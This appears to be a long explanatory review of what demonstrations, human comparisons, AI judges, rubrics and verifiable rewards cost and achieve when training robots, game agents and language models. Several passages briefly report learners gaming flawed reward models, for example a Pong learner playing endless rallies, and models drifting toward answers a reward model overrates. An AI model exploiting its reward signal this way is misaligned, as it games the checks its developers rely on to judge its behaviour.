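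The real people did better with the comparisons. Many had trouble steering the arm, and the robot that learned only from demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block was closer than in training, this robot sometimes didn't try to reach the target. Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future training, but they didn't rate it as significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, so 15 comparisons meant about 11 minutes of waiting. One participant also found it hard to work out what they were being asked in the comparisons.

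Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, addressed the second complaint. A program that only tries to halve the remaining possibilities might ask whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which no passenger could answer. Their version also considers how uncertain the person would be about the answer. People found its questions easier, and it learned faster. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that the program learns most when the demonstrations come before the comparisons, although the order made only a small difference in simulations. They add that comparisons are useful because people may not want a machine to copy them. In one study, people preferred self-driving cars that drove more timidly than they did.

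Merker and colleagues provide more recent figures on effort. Twelve people compared clips of a robot arm on a screen. Another twelve, in the same group's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), had physically guided a real arm to correct its behaviour. All of them filled in the same workload questionnaire, on which lower scores mean less effort:

| | Comparisons | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
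| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. With such small groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in mental effort, but it provides no good evidence that comparing takes less. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn in their 2021 survey that watching two clips may take more time or thought than the small number of answers suggests. Telling people which aspect of the movement to look at, such as the arm's distance from a person, reduced their workload and improved the reward that the robot learned, though some participants disliked having to focus on a single aspect.

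### Why the judge has to stay

The judge never has to do the task, so all the comparisons could be collected at the start. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they tried this. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The judge was a program that never made a mistake, so human error can't explain these results.

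If people judge only early clips, which show a beginner's play, the reward model learns what separates bad play from slightly less bad play. As the learner improves, it reaches states that none of those clips contained. The model's predictions there may be badly wrong, and training pushes the learner towards whatever the model overrates. A cloned driver fails for a similar reason when it reaches states that its demonstrations did not contain. In the standard method, people judge the learner's current behaviour throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues found that learners still exploited faults in the reward model, but only temporarily, because the faulty behaviour soon appeared in the clips and the judge marked it down.

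Like DAgger's expert, the judge has to answer questions about states that the learner has chosen, but the questions are different. If the car is in a ditch, DAgger's expert has to name the steering angle that would get it out. The judge sees two clips, one of the car spinning its wheels at the bottom and one of it creeping up the bank, and picks the second. The judge doesn't need to know whether there was a better angle or how the car got into the ditch. Christiano's contractors had instructions to consider only what happened in the clip and ignore how the learner got there. The program discarded any pair that they declined to compare.

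A learner that has only comparisons must work out for itself how to get the car out of the ditch. If none of its attempts gets the car up the bank, the judge can only compare failed attempts. An expert who knows how to drive out of a ditch could use a few labels to show the learner what to do.

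## Are judgements cheaper than demonstrations for language models?

A person can teach a language model by writing a good answer to a question, or by picking the better of two answers the model has written. Each judgement usually takes less time than a written answer, but developers have often collected far more judgements than written answers. The best-known projects have used both.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, an expert writes an answer to each *prompt*, the text that a user gives the model, and engineers train the model on these answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as a close relative of behaviour cloning, and both use the same logarithmic loss.

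### Three projects that set the pattern

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta used the same approach on a larger scale for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023).

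| Project | Answers written by people | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | About 117,000, already on the site | 64,832 comparisons |
| InstructGPT | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons |

The Reddit summaries cost nothing, because users had written them for their own posts. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, which works out to about two minutes or more per comparison. Comparing video clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds. OpenAI hired the labellers through a freelance site and two labelling companies. The labellers first wrote what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then read the post and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Even so, two labellers agreed only 72% of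 the time.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of their advantage. The experiment also doesn't show that judgements are a better use of labellers' time. A fair test would have required labellers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries for a supervised model to copy, which Stiennon and colleagues ruled out as prohibitively expensive.

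Free demonstrations can also be bad. News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail come with short highlights, which researchers had long used as examples of good summaries. Labellers rated these highlights 5.54 out of 7 on average and the article's first three sentences 6.23. Most of this difference was due to length. But when researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences, 10 of the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, so a model that imitates such highlights learns to make things up.

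For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. Ranking saves reading time, because four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Many of these are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A ranking of nine answers carries at most log2(9!) ≈ 18 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could carry 36. When Ouyang and colleagues treated the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

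InstructGPT's answers won 73% of comparisons against a model trained only on the written answers. But InstructGPT's own training started from such a model, so the result measures how much judgements add to demonstrations and doesn't show how well judgements would work alone.

Meta stopped collecting written answers after its researchers compared 180 of them with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good. It moved the effort to comparisons between answers and collected about 51 for every written answer. Many of the researchers had originally preferred written answers because they give the model information about every word. *Llama 2* gives several reasons for the change. People write with very different skill, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers too. It also can't outperform the best writers, whereas people can judge answers better than any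 they could write. The researchers also found comparisons cheaper and faster, though they gave no figures. They didn't test these explanations separately.

In all three projects, reinforcement learning began from a model that had already learned from written answers. OpenAI's teams also used that model as an anchor. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

r(x, y) − β × log[π_new(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

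where r is the reward model's score and π_SFT is the supervised model. With β = 0.05, one of the values for the Reddit models, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23. This penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

### What one item costs

Few projects publish how long people worked on their data or what they were paid. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates checked whether models' answers matched known correct ones. Together they made 10,800 judgements, and each spent about six hours and received $75. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that paying people £9 an hour to label 5,000 TikTok comments in a study of hate speech cost $416. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28.

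Professional work is at the other extreme. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to AI and then joined an AI training project. She and several hundred others wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. The advertisement that led her to the company offered at least $45 an hour.

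| Item | Time per item | Price per item |
|---|---|---|
| A student checks an answer against a known one | 6 seconds | 2 cents |
| A paid worker labels a comment | About 25 seconds | 8 cents |
| GPT-5.2 labels a comment | Not given | 0.1 cents |
| A trained labeller compares two summaries | About 2 minutes or more | Not given |
| A professional writes a prompt, an ideal answer and criteria | Several hours | $135, if it takes three hours at $45 |

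The tasks in the table differ, so we can't use it to calculate a price ratio between judging and writing. That would require the same people to do both for the same prompts. The table does show how much the price of a judgement depends on what the judge has to read and find out.

Reinforcement learning also needs many more judgements than a person could give. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* treats 64 attempts per task as typical, based on how DeepSeek-R1 was trained. If each judgement took two minutes, a person would need over two hours to judge the attempts at a single task. Developers therefore use a reward model, an AI judge, or a check that needs no judgement.

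### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates answers according to written instructions. *Llama 2* describes an early version that Anthropic researchers developed in 2022. Instead of relying on written demonstrations, they had a model criticise and revise its own answers. A model also ranked answers, but people still had to write the principles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar division of work, in which AI judges received nearly the same guidelines as the human labellers, along with up to eight already labelled pairs.

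In the hate-speech study, a human label cost about 77 times as much as an AI label. An AI judge costs more to run when it has to read a long answer and several pages of criteria, but people also take longer to do such work.

How well AI judges agree with people depends on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response violated a particular written rule, which is a fairly narrow question. It agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Choosing the better of two whole answers is harder, and agreement varies with the pair. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judgements decided which of two grammar corrections was better. When all three agreed, their choice matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases. When they split two to one, the majority choice matched in 57.9%, not much better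 than chance. The researchers discarded the split pairs, which improves the training data but leaves the model without guidance on the difficult cases.

Human judges have the same trouble. When comparing Reddit summaries, the best labellers agreed with the researchers on about 85% of the easiest pairs, while the weakest agreed on 65% of the hardest, which were pairs of summaries by the same trained model. As a model improves, its answers may differ less in quality, which makes them harder to judge. A wrong choice between two almost equally good answers does little harm, but it also teaches the model almost nothing.

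### When a check replaces the judge

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against *unit tests*, which check whether the code gives the right output for chosen inputs. Researchers call a reward based on such checks a *verifiable reward*. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, reinforcement learning has worked best for language models on tasks of this kind, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 improved most on them.

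Checking an answer then costs almost nothing, but the attempts do not. Mechanize assumes that an attempt at a long task uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The cost of one task in one training run is then

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480,

or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it sells such tasks and wants developers to spend more on them. Still, the calculation shows why a badly designed task can be expensive even if it was cheap to buy: the developer pays for 64 attempts that teach the model little.

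Someone also has to supply the problem and the correct answer or the tests. These already exist in large numbers for school mathematics, but for a program that has to order a meal through a website, someone has to build a safe copy of the site for it to practise on. SemiAnalysis reports that such copies often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

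### What experts are now paid to produce

Most professional work has no equivalent of a unit test, because no program can decide whether an advertisement is persuasive or a financial analysis is sound. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like. An AI judge can then apply these lists of criteria, called *rubrics*, to each attempt.

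Much of this work goes through companies such as Mercor, which hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The contractors also use rubrics to grade models on small tasks such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing a rubric to designing the bar exam for lawyers. The highest-paid contractors earn far more than Katya's advertised rate, as the title indicates.

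Experts are therefore still needed, even where reinforcement learning has replaced imitation, but a rubric can be used many times. If Katya's three-hour task cost $135 and the model attempted it 64 times in each of five runs, the expert's work would cost 42 cents per attempt. An ideal answer for supervised fine-tuning shows the model only one way to do the task, however often the model trains on it.

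### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for judgements rests largely on the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Many computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. The gap is widest in formal mathematics, where a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. It can accept a proof that no expert had found, and that nobody could therefore have supplied as a demonstration. But someone has to state the theorem correctly in the checker's language, and the model still has to find the proof.

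The gap may also explain why reinforcement learning can get more out of the same data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why a two-stage method, which trains a reward model on human comparisons and then uses it to train the language model, usually works better than learning from the comparisons directly. Direct methods, such as Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The two-stage method's advantage is puzzling because the reward model can only lose information about the comparisons, and the answers that the language model then writes contain no new human judgements.

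Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same policy. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that the reward model gives them 2 and 1. If reinforcement learning includes a bonus for varied answers, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward):

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27.

The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1, just as the rewards do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1 means people prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A policy fitted directly to the comparisons has to reach the same difference in log-probability, so both methods fit the data equally well. The proof assumes that training is perfect and that policies and reward models can represent the same preferences.

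The experiments gave a different result. Swamy and colleagues trained small language models in two ways, using the same starting model, Reddit comparisons and DPO loss. In the direct method, they trained the language model on the human comparisons. In the two-stage method, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries per post, and trained it on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. The two-stage method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data.

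They tested several explanations for the gap. The number of training steps was the same, so extra training couldn't account for it. Nearly tripling the number of posts for which the model wrote summaries barely helped. The two-stage method still improved results when all the comparisons came from a single model, so varied data wasn't necessary.

The remaining explanation is that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. In summarisation, a reward model judges a finished summary, while a policy has to choose each word by considering everything that could follow it. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn. Once the reward model has learned one, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are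 best under some simple rule, whereas direct fitting has to search among all policies. In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best summary about as well as one of the same size.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the two-stage method gained only about 1 percentage point. Then they replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. Predicting this score effectively requires predicting the human-written summary, so it is no easier than writing that summary. With this score, the two-stage method gained nothing. These experiments covered only summarisation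 by fairly small models, so they are good evidence about that task but only suggestive about others. The researchers claim only that their explanation has the least evidence against it.

For essays, advice and long research tasks, judging an answer is often nearly as hard as writing one. A reader can easily see that an essay is well organised, but checking its facts may require repeating the research. Good advice may look no different from bad advice until someone has followed it. Ouyang and colleagues originally asked their contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The contractors also hadn't written most of the prompts, so they could only guess what the user wanted.

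In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI judge agreed 75.3% of the time with the majority of three experts about which of two research plans was better. On individual criteria, the AI judges agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said that a plan failed the criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they said that it met it. A judge that rejected nearly everything would produce similar figures. It would catch most bad plans but withhold the reward from many good ones, so a learner couldn't learn to repeat those successes.

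### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same model

Comparisons that begin with the same model don't consistently favour either method. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a language model trained to correct or withdraw claims it had made up. In one test, supervised fine-tuning improved on the original model by 8 percentage points, and reinforcement learning scored more than 15 points higher than supervised fine-tuning. In a second test, which also measured how often the model made things up, reinforcement learning reduced made-up claims more than three times as much as supervised fine-tuning did. The supervised result comes from one run, and the researchers tried only two learning rates, one of which often made the model unstable and caused it to produce gibberish. A more careful attempt might have narrowed the gap.

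Reinforcement learning also consistently did better in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), a study of legal translation. The paper relates this result to earlier experiments by Chu and colleagues with an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. In those experiments, supervised models tended to memorise their training examples and did poorly on unfamiliar ones, while models trained with reinforcement learning generalised better.

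*Vela* (2026) reports the opposite order. It fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18,800 examples drawn from users' behaviour. On two benchmarks, this model scored higher than the original model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning gave the best results, scoring 7.7 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on both benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs used only 2,000 and 2,330 tasks, but this difference in the amount of data is realistic if recordings of users' behaviour already exist and good training tasks have to be built.

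How a model imitates also affects what it can learn afterwards. *PriFT* (2026) compares several forms of supervised fine-tuning as starting points for the same reinforcement learning. One earlier variant, DFT, gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning at first but improved less during reinforcement learning, so the model that scores best before reinforcement learning may not be the best one to start from. PriFT, which keeps the model closer to its pretrained state than DFT, did well at both stages. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached an average score of 47.65 after reinforcement learning, about 5 points above the best of the older methods.

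In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) wrote a short constitution of principles about safety, helpfulness and honesty, and trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on safety questions. They then tested whether the copies would object to nonsensical questions on unrelated subjects. Neither reinforcement learning with an AI judge that applied the constitution nor fine-tuning on the model's own revised answers improved the model on this test. On-policy distillation from a copy of the model that could read the constitution did. The test had only 50 questions. It also measured how well the training carried over to a new kind of question, so the reward may still have improved the model's answers to safety questions.

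### When a few good demonstrations are enough

A small number of well-chosen answers can do more than a large collection of mediocre ones. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the one trained on answers to 13,000 prompts. The public collections were mostly tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas over half of what OpenAI's customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Meta's results also improved notably when its researchers replaced millions of outside examples with several thousand of their own.

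People can also help a model write its own demonstrations. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote criticisms of a model's summaries instead of better summaries. The model produced several revisions for each criticism, a program picked the one that followed the criticism best, and the model then trained on the chosen revisions. With only 100 criticisms, its summaries became roughly as good as those written by people. This works only if the model can act on a criticism. In a simple test where models were told to remove offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.7%.

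## What do rewards and demonstrations cost in games and robotics?

Most games come with a reward, because the program already keeps score. A lost game breaks nothing, and the next one can start immediately. A robot has no built-in score, and each failed attempt takes time and may leave a mess to clean up. Demonstrations are also harder to get in robotics, because many people play chess online for fun but few operate robot arms for fun.

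### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by imitating people. Its first network trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that people had played online, and learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved the network with reinforcement learning by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

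These demonstrations cost almost nothing, but DeepMind soon stopped using them. In October 2017 it presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and used search as its expert. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Two people playing one-hour games without a break would need about 560 years to play that many. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

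AlphaZero, which followed two months later, used the same approach for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. In chess it played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The reward came directly from the rules of chess, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games, a total of 45,000 chip-hours for chess alone.

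### Games with rare rewards

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program played many other games better than a professional tester but scored 0 in this one. Ibarz and colleagues later found that recordings of expert play helped in this game, but human comparisons alone didn't.

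In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen at OpenAI needed only one recording of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge to train a program to score 74,500 points in the game. They started the program near the end of the recording and moved the starting point back each time it did at least as well as the person had from there. The program never had to copy the person's moves, because the recording only supplied places to start.

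Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues described in 2021, did well in the same game without any recorded demonstration. It saved the state of the game whenever it reached somewhere new, returned to promising saved states and explored from there. Demonstrations are therefore less necessary when a program can restore any earlier state exactly, which a robot cannot do after dropping a glass.

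### Minecraft, with and without a score

Minecraft is a game of digging and building in a world made of blocks. A program can easily check some of its goals, such as finding a diamond, but an untrained policy acting at random will practically never find one. In 2022 OpenAI paid contractors to record about 2,000 hours of play, with every key press and mouse movement. A network trained on these recordings learned to infer the key presses from video alone, and OpenAI used it to label 70,000 hours of ordinary internet video. A policy trained to imitate the labelled video, and then trained with rewards for useful items, made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. The same reinforcement learning got almost no reward when it started from a random network.

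By 2025 this task no longer required human play. Danijar Hafner and colleagues described DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds from rewards for 12 milestones, the first of which was collecting a log of wood. It learned to predict how the game would respond and did much of its practising inside these predictions. People still had to know the steps to a diamond before they could list the milestones. Later that year, its successor, Dreamer 4, instead learned a model of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and practised only inside that model.

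Other Minecraft tasks have no score. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with four such tasks: finding a cave, building a waterfall, trapping two animals in a pen and building a village house. A written description defines each task, and the competition's public data include recordings of people looking for a cave. No simple test can distinguish a good house from a bad one, but a person can easily choose the better of two houses.

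DIP-RL generates comparisons without asking a person to judge them. It pairs a clip of human play with a clip of the learner's play, records the human clip as better and trains a reward model on the result. Novoseller and colleagues tested this on chopping down trees, with 25 demonstrations and the game's own score hidden from the learner, and report that it performed competitively with other methods. The test was simple, since every attempt began at the same spot in the same world and needed at most four logs. The full controls allow more than a million combinations of buttons and camera movements, so the researchers also removed those irrelevant to chopping. Even if the learner becomes as good as the person, the program still records its play as worse.

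Recent agents built to play many games rely heavily on recordings. NitroGen, which NVIDIA and university researchers released around the start of 2026, learned from 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The researchers chose videos that showed the player's controller on screen, so a program could read off the button presses. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (November 2025) also began with recorded human play, then practised in new games on tasks that the language model Gemini set and scored. One agent can use the same controls in hundreds of games, but researchers would need a separate way to extract a score from each game, and many tasks a player might request have no score.

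### Recording a robot by remote control

People usually record robot demonstrations by *teleoperation*, or remote control. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that collected 80,809 hours of these demonstrations with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. Each robot has one arm on a wheeled base. The operator moves a device whose joints match the robot's, and the robot copies the device's posture. A small game controller drives the base, turns the head and opens the gripper. Operators have to be trained first, but can then work from centres far from the robots, which makes it easier to recruit them.

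The project trained the policy on 15,952 hours of recordings, a fifth of the original total. The researchers first selected 75 tasks, which account for about 38,000 hours, and then discarded recordings with delays, sudden jumps in joint position, unusual durations or damaged video.

An hour of recording also takes more than an hour of work. *Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the total working time for a smaller collection of household tasks, such as putting a pen in a holder. Two operators spent four eight-hour days on 600 demonstrations. That is 64 person-hours for 24 hours of recordings, because the operators also had to prepare and reset the scene and take breaks. An average demonstration lasted 2.4 minutes and took 6.4 minutes of work. At the same ratio, 80,809 hours of recordings would take about 215,000 person-hours, or more than 100 people working full time for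 a year. Some teams add a second worker. To speed up collection, *Duet* (2026), a two-robot project, used its most experienced operator and sometimes an assistant who quickly reset the workspace.

Thousands of hours of demonstrations don't guarantee a reliable robot. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, released 3,553 hours of demonstrations covering 195 tasks. While comparing network designs, they trained policies on an internal collection of 7,000 hours. One of the best designs completed 73.5% of attempts to throw bottles into a bin, 23.2% of attempts to load a dish rack and 2% of attempts to turn mugs the right way up. Longer training and larger batches improved the results, but they note that complex skills often need a further stage such as DAgger.

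### Where a robot's reward comes from

In a simulator, the reward can be a formula. For a walking robot, an engineer might reward forward speed and subtract a penalty for using energy or leaning too far. The simulator already stores every position and speed, so calculating the reward takes almost no time. A real robot has to measure them, and some, such as the position of a crumpled shirt, are hard to define.

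Sometimes a sensor can detect success. One of Zheng's tasks, putting a phone on a wireless charger, counted as done only when charging began, which a phone can detect by itself. Few household tasks produce such a clear signal.

A small network can take the place of a missing sensor. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise from camera images whether a task was finished. An operator typically collected 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure in about five minutes. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, but even a low error rate can matter when the program checks every image. If a classifier mistakenly reports success in 1% of images and checks 50 images per attempt, the share of failed attempts that earn a reward is

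1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%,

assuming that the errors are independent. Errors on similar images tend to occur together, so the true share would probably be lower. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples where necessary to correct such errors.

For tasks such as folding laundry, a person may have to grade each attempt. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had raters judge several aspects of quality, then combined those judgments into a single label of success or failure.

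A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, can also mark attempts. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) distinguishes models that detect success from those that estimate progress during the attempt. Progress estimates give the learner more information, but usually require large collections of robot data or a specially trained model. The paper's method uses an existing model, without further training, to check for success.

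*RoboReward* (2026) tested models as judges of a real robot arm that had to move a toy monkey onto a towel and open a drawer. More accurate judges produced better policies, but rewards given by humans still worked better. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested two reward models. Both judged one of four groups of simulated tasks poorly, and the learner improved least on that group. One reward model counted an attempt as successful only if it estimated the probability of success at 0.85 or higher. A higher threshold rewards fewer failed attempts, but it also misses more successful ones.

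### Two hours of practice

Luo and colleagues used their classifiers in HIL-SERL, a system in which a real robot learns by reinforcement learning while a person helps. Training goes as follows:

1. An operator collects the examples for the classifier.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises and gets a reward whenever the classifier detects success. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's recent practice.
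4. If the robot gets stuck, the operator takes over with a hand controller, moves it to a better position and lets it continue.

The operator takes over much as in HG-DAgger, but the robot doesn't have to copy the correction. The reward shows whether the correction led to success, and the robot can learn a faster way to do the same thing. The table gives results for four of the tasks, with 100 tests of each policy.

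| Task | Robot training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Imitation's success rate averaged 49.7% across the tasks. The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. The imitation learners had the same number of practice attempts and about as many corrections, so extra human help doesn't explain the difference. In two tasks, including whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the robot moved too fast for anyone to correct it, so the HIL-SERL policies were compared with policies cloned from 50 or 200 demonstrations. A policy that succeeds in 100 of 100 tests may still fail up to about 3% of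 the time. The tasks were also narrow. In the memory card task, for example, the robot started with the card already in its gripper.

When Luo and colleagues repeated three tasks using only the reward, with no demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time at inserting the memory card, never at fitting the dashboard panel, and every time at flipping an object in a pan. In HIL-SERL, the operator intervened often at first and eventually not at all, whereas with HG-DAgger the need for corrections did not fall steadily.

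Robots can also practise only the hardest part of a task. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) starts with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The VLA picks up an Ethernet plug, and a much smaller network learns by reinforcement learning to adjust the VLA's movements as it inserts the plug. According to the accompanying paper, *RL Token* (2026), the small network sets 140 numbers per decision, 14 for each time step. After training on 15 minutes of robot data, the robot was faster than every human demonstration in half of its test attempts. Its median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for a human operator.

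*BEE* (2026) reports better results from learning how consistent people's corrections are in each direction. People may agree closely on how far left a gripper should move but vary in how they tilt it, so BEE keeps the policy close to the corrections only where they are consistent. It succeeded 91.2% of the time on its own tasks, compared with 57.5% for Physical Intelligence's method. The paper justifies using corrections on the grounds that letting a real robot explore freely would cost far too much.

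### Learning from experience and corrections

Physical Intelligence's larger system, Recap, improves the whole VLA. It starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then adds demonstrations of the task in question. According to *π*0.6* (2025), the company's own summary, this isn't enough because demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but making it succeed every time is very hard.

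The robot therefore attempts the task repeatedly, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an expert also takes over to correct a mistake. Each step costs the robot 1 point, and a failed attempt costs a large number of extra points. A network learns to predict the *value* V of a situation, the total reward still to come. In attempts that succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* A of the next N steps is

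A = reward over those N steps + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the network predicts 300 more steps. If it predicts only 200 after the next 50 steps, then

A = −50 − 200 + 300 = 50,

so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If it drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 330 steps, A is −50 − 330 + 300 = −80.

The program then adds "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input for actions whose advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. It always labels the expert's corrections positive. The VLA learns to reproduce all of these actions by ordinary supervised learning. When the robot is working, the program always gives the VLA the positive label, so it produces the better kind of action. The training is still imitation in form, but the success marks determine which of the robot's own actions the VLA should imitate.

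Amin and colleagues trained the model to fold T-shirts and shorts using only the robots' own attempts, with 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes was harder, and each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice what it had been at the start. If every attempt had run to the time limit used in the tests, a round would have taken about 17 robot-hours for laundry and 160 for boxes, not counting resets.

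Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding a wide range of laundry, and roughly halved failures, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Two other reinforcement learning methods did much worse at folding with the same data, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The comparison doesn't show whether the people involved would have achieved as much by recording more demonstrations.

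Zheng and colleagues started with 300 human demonstrations, which took 32 person-hours to collect. A program based on a language model then learned, mostly in simulation, when the robots' policy was likely to fail and how to recover. On the real robots, the program took over from the policy when necessary, and the successful attempts were later used to train the policy by imitation. One person supervised four robots and collected 600 successful attempts in six hours, or 36 seconds of human time for each.

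After training on these attempts and 600 simulated ones, the policy succeeded 79.2% of the time without the program's help. A policy trained on 600 human demonstrations succeeded 68.4% of the time. The first policy took about 38 person-hours and the second 64. But Zheng and colleagues did not record the time they spent building and debugging the simulation, so the saving in labour is smaller than this difference, and there may be none for a single set of tasks.

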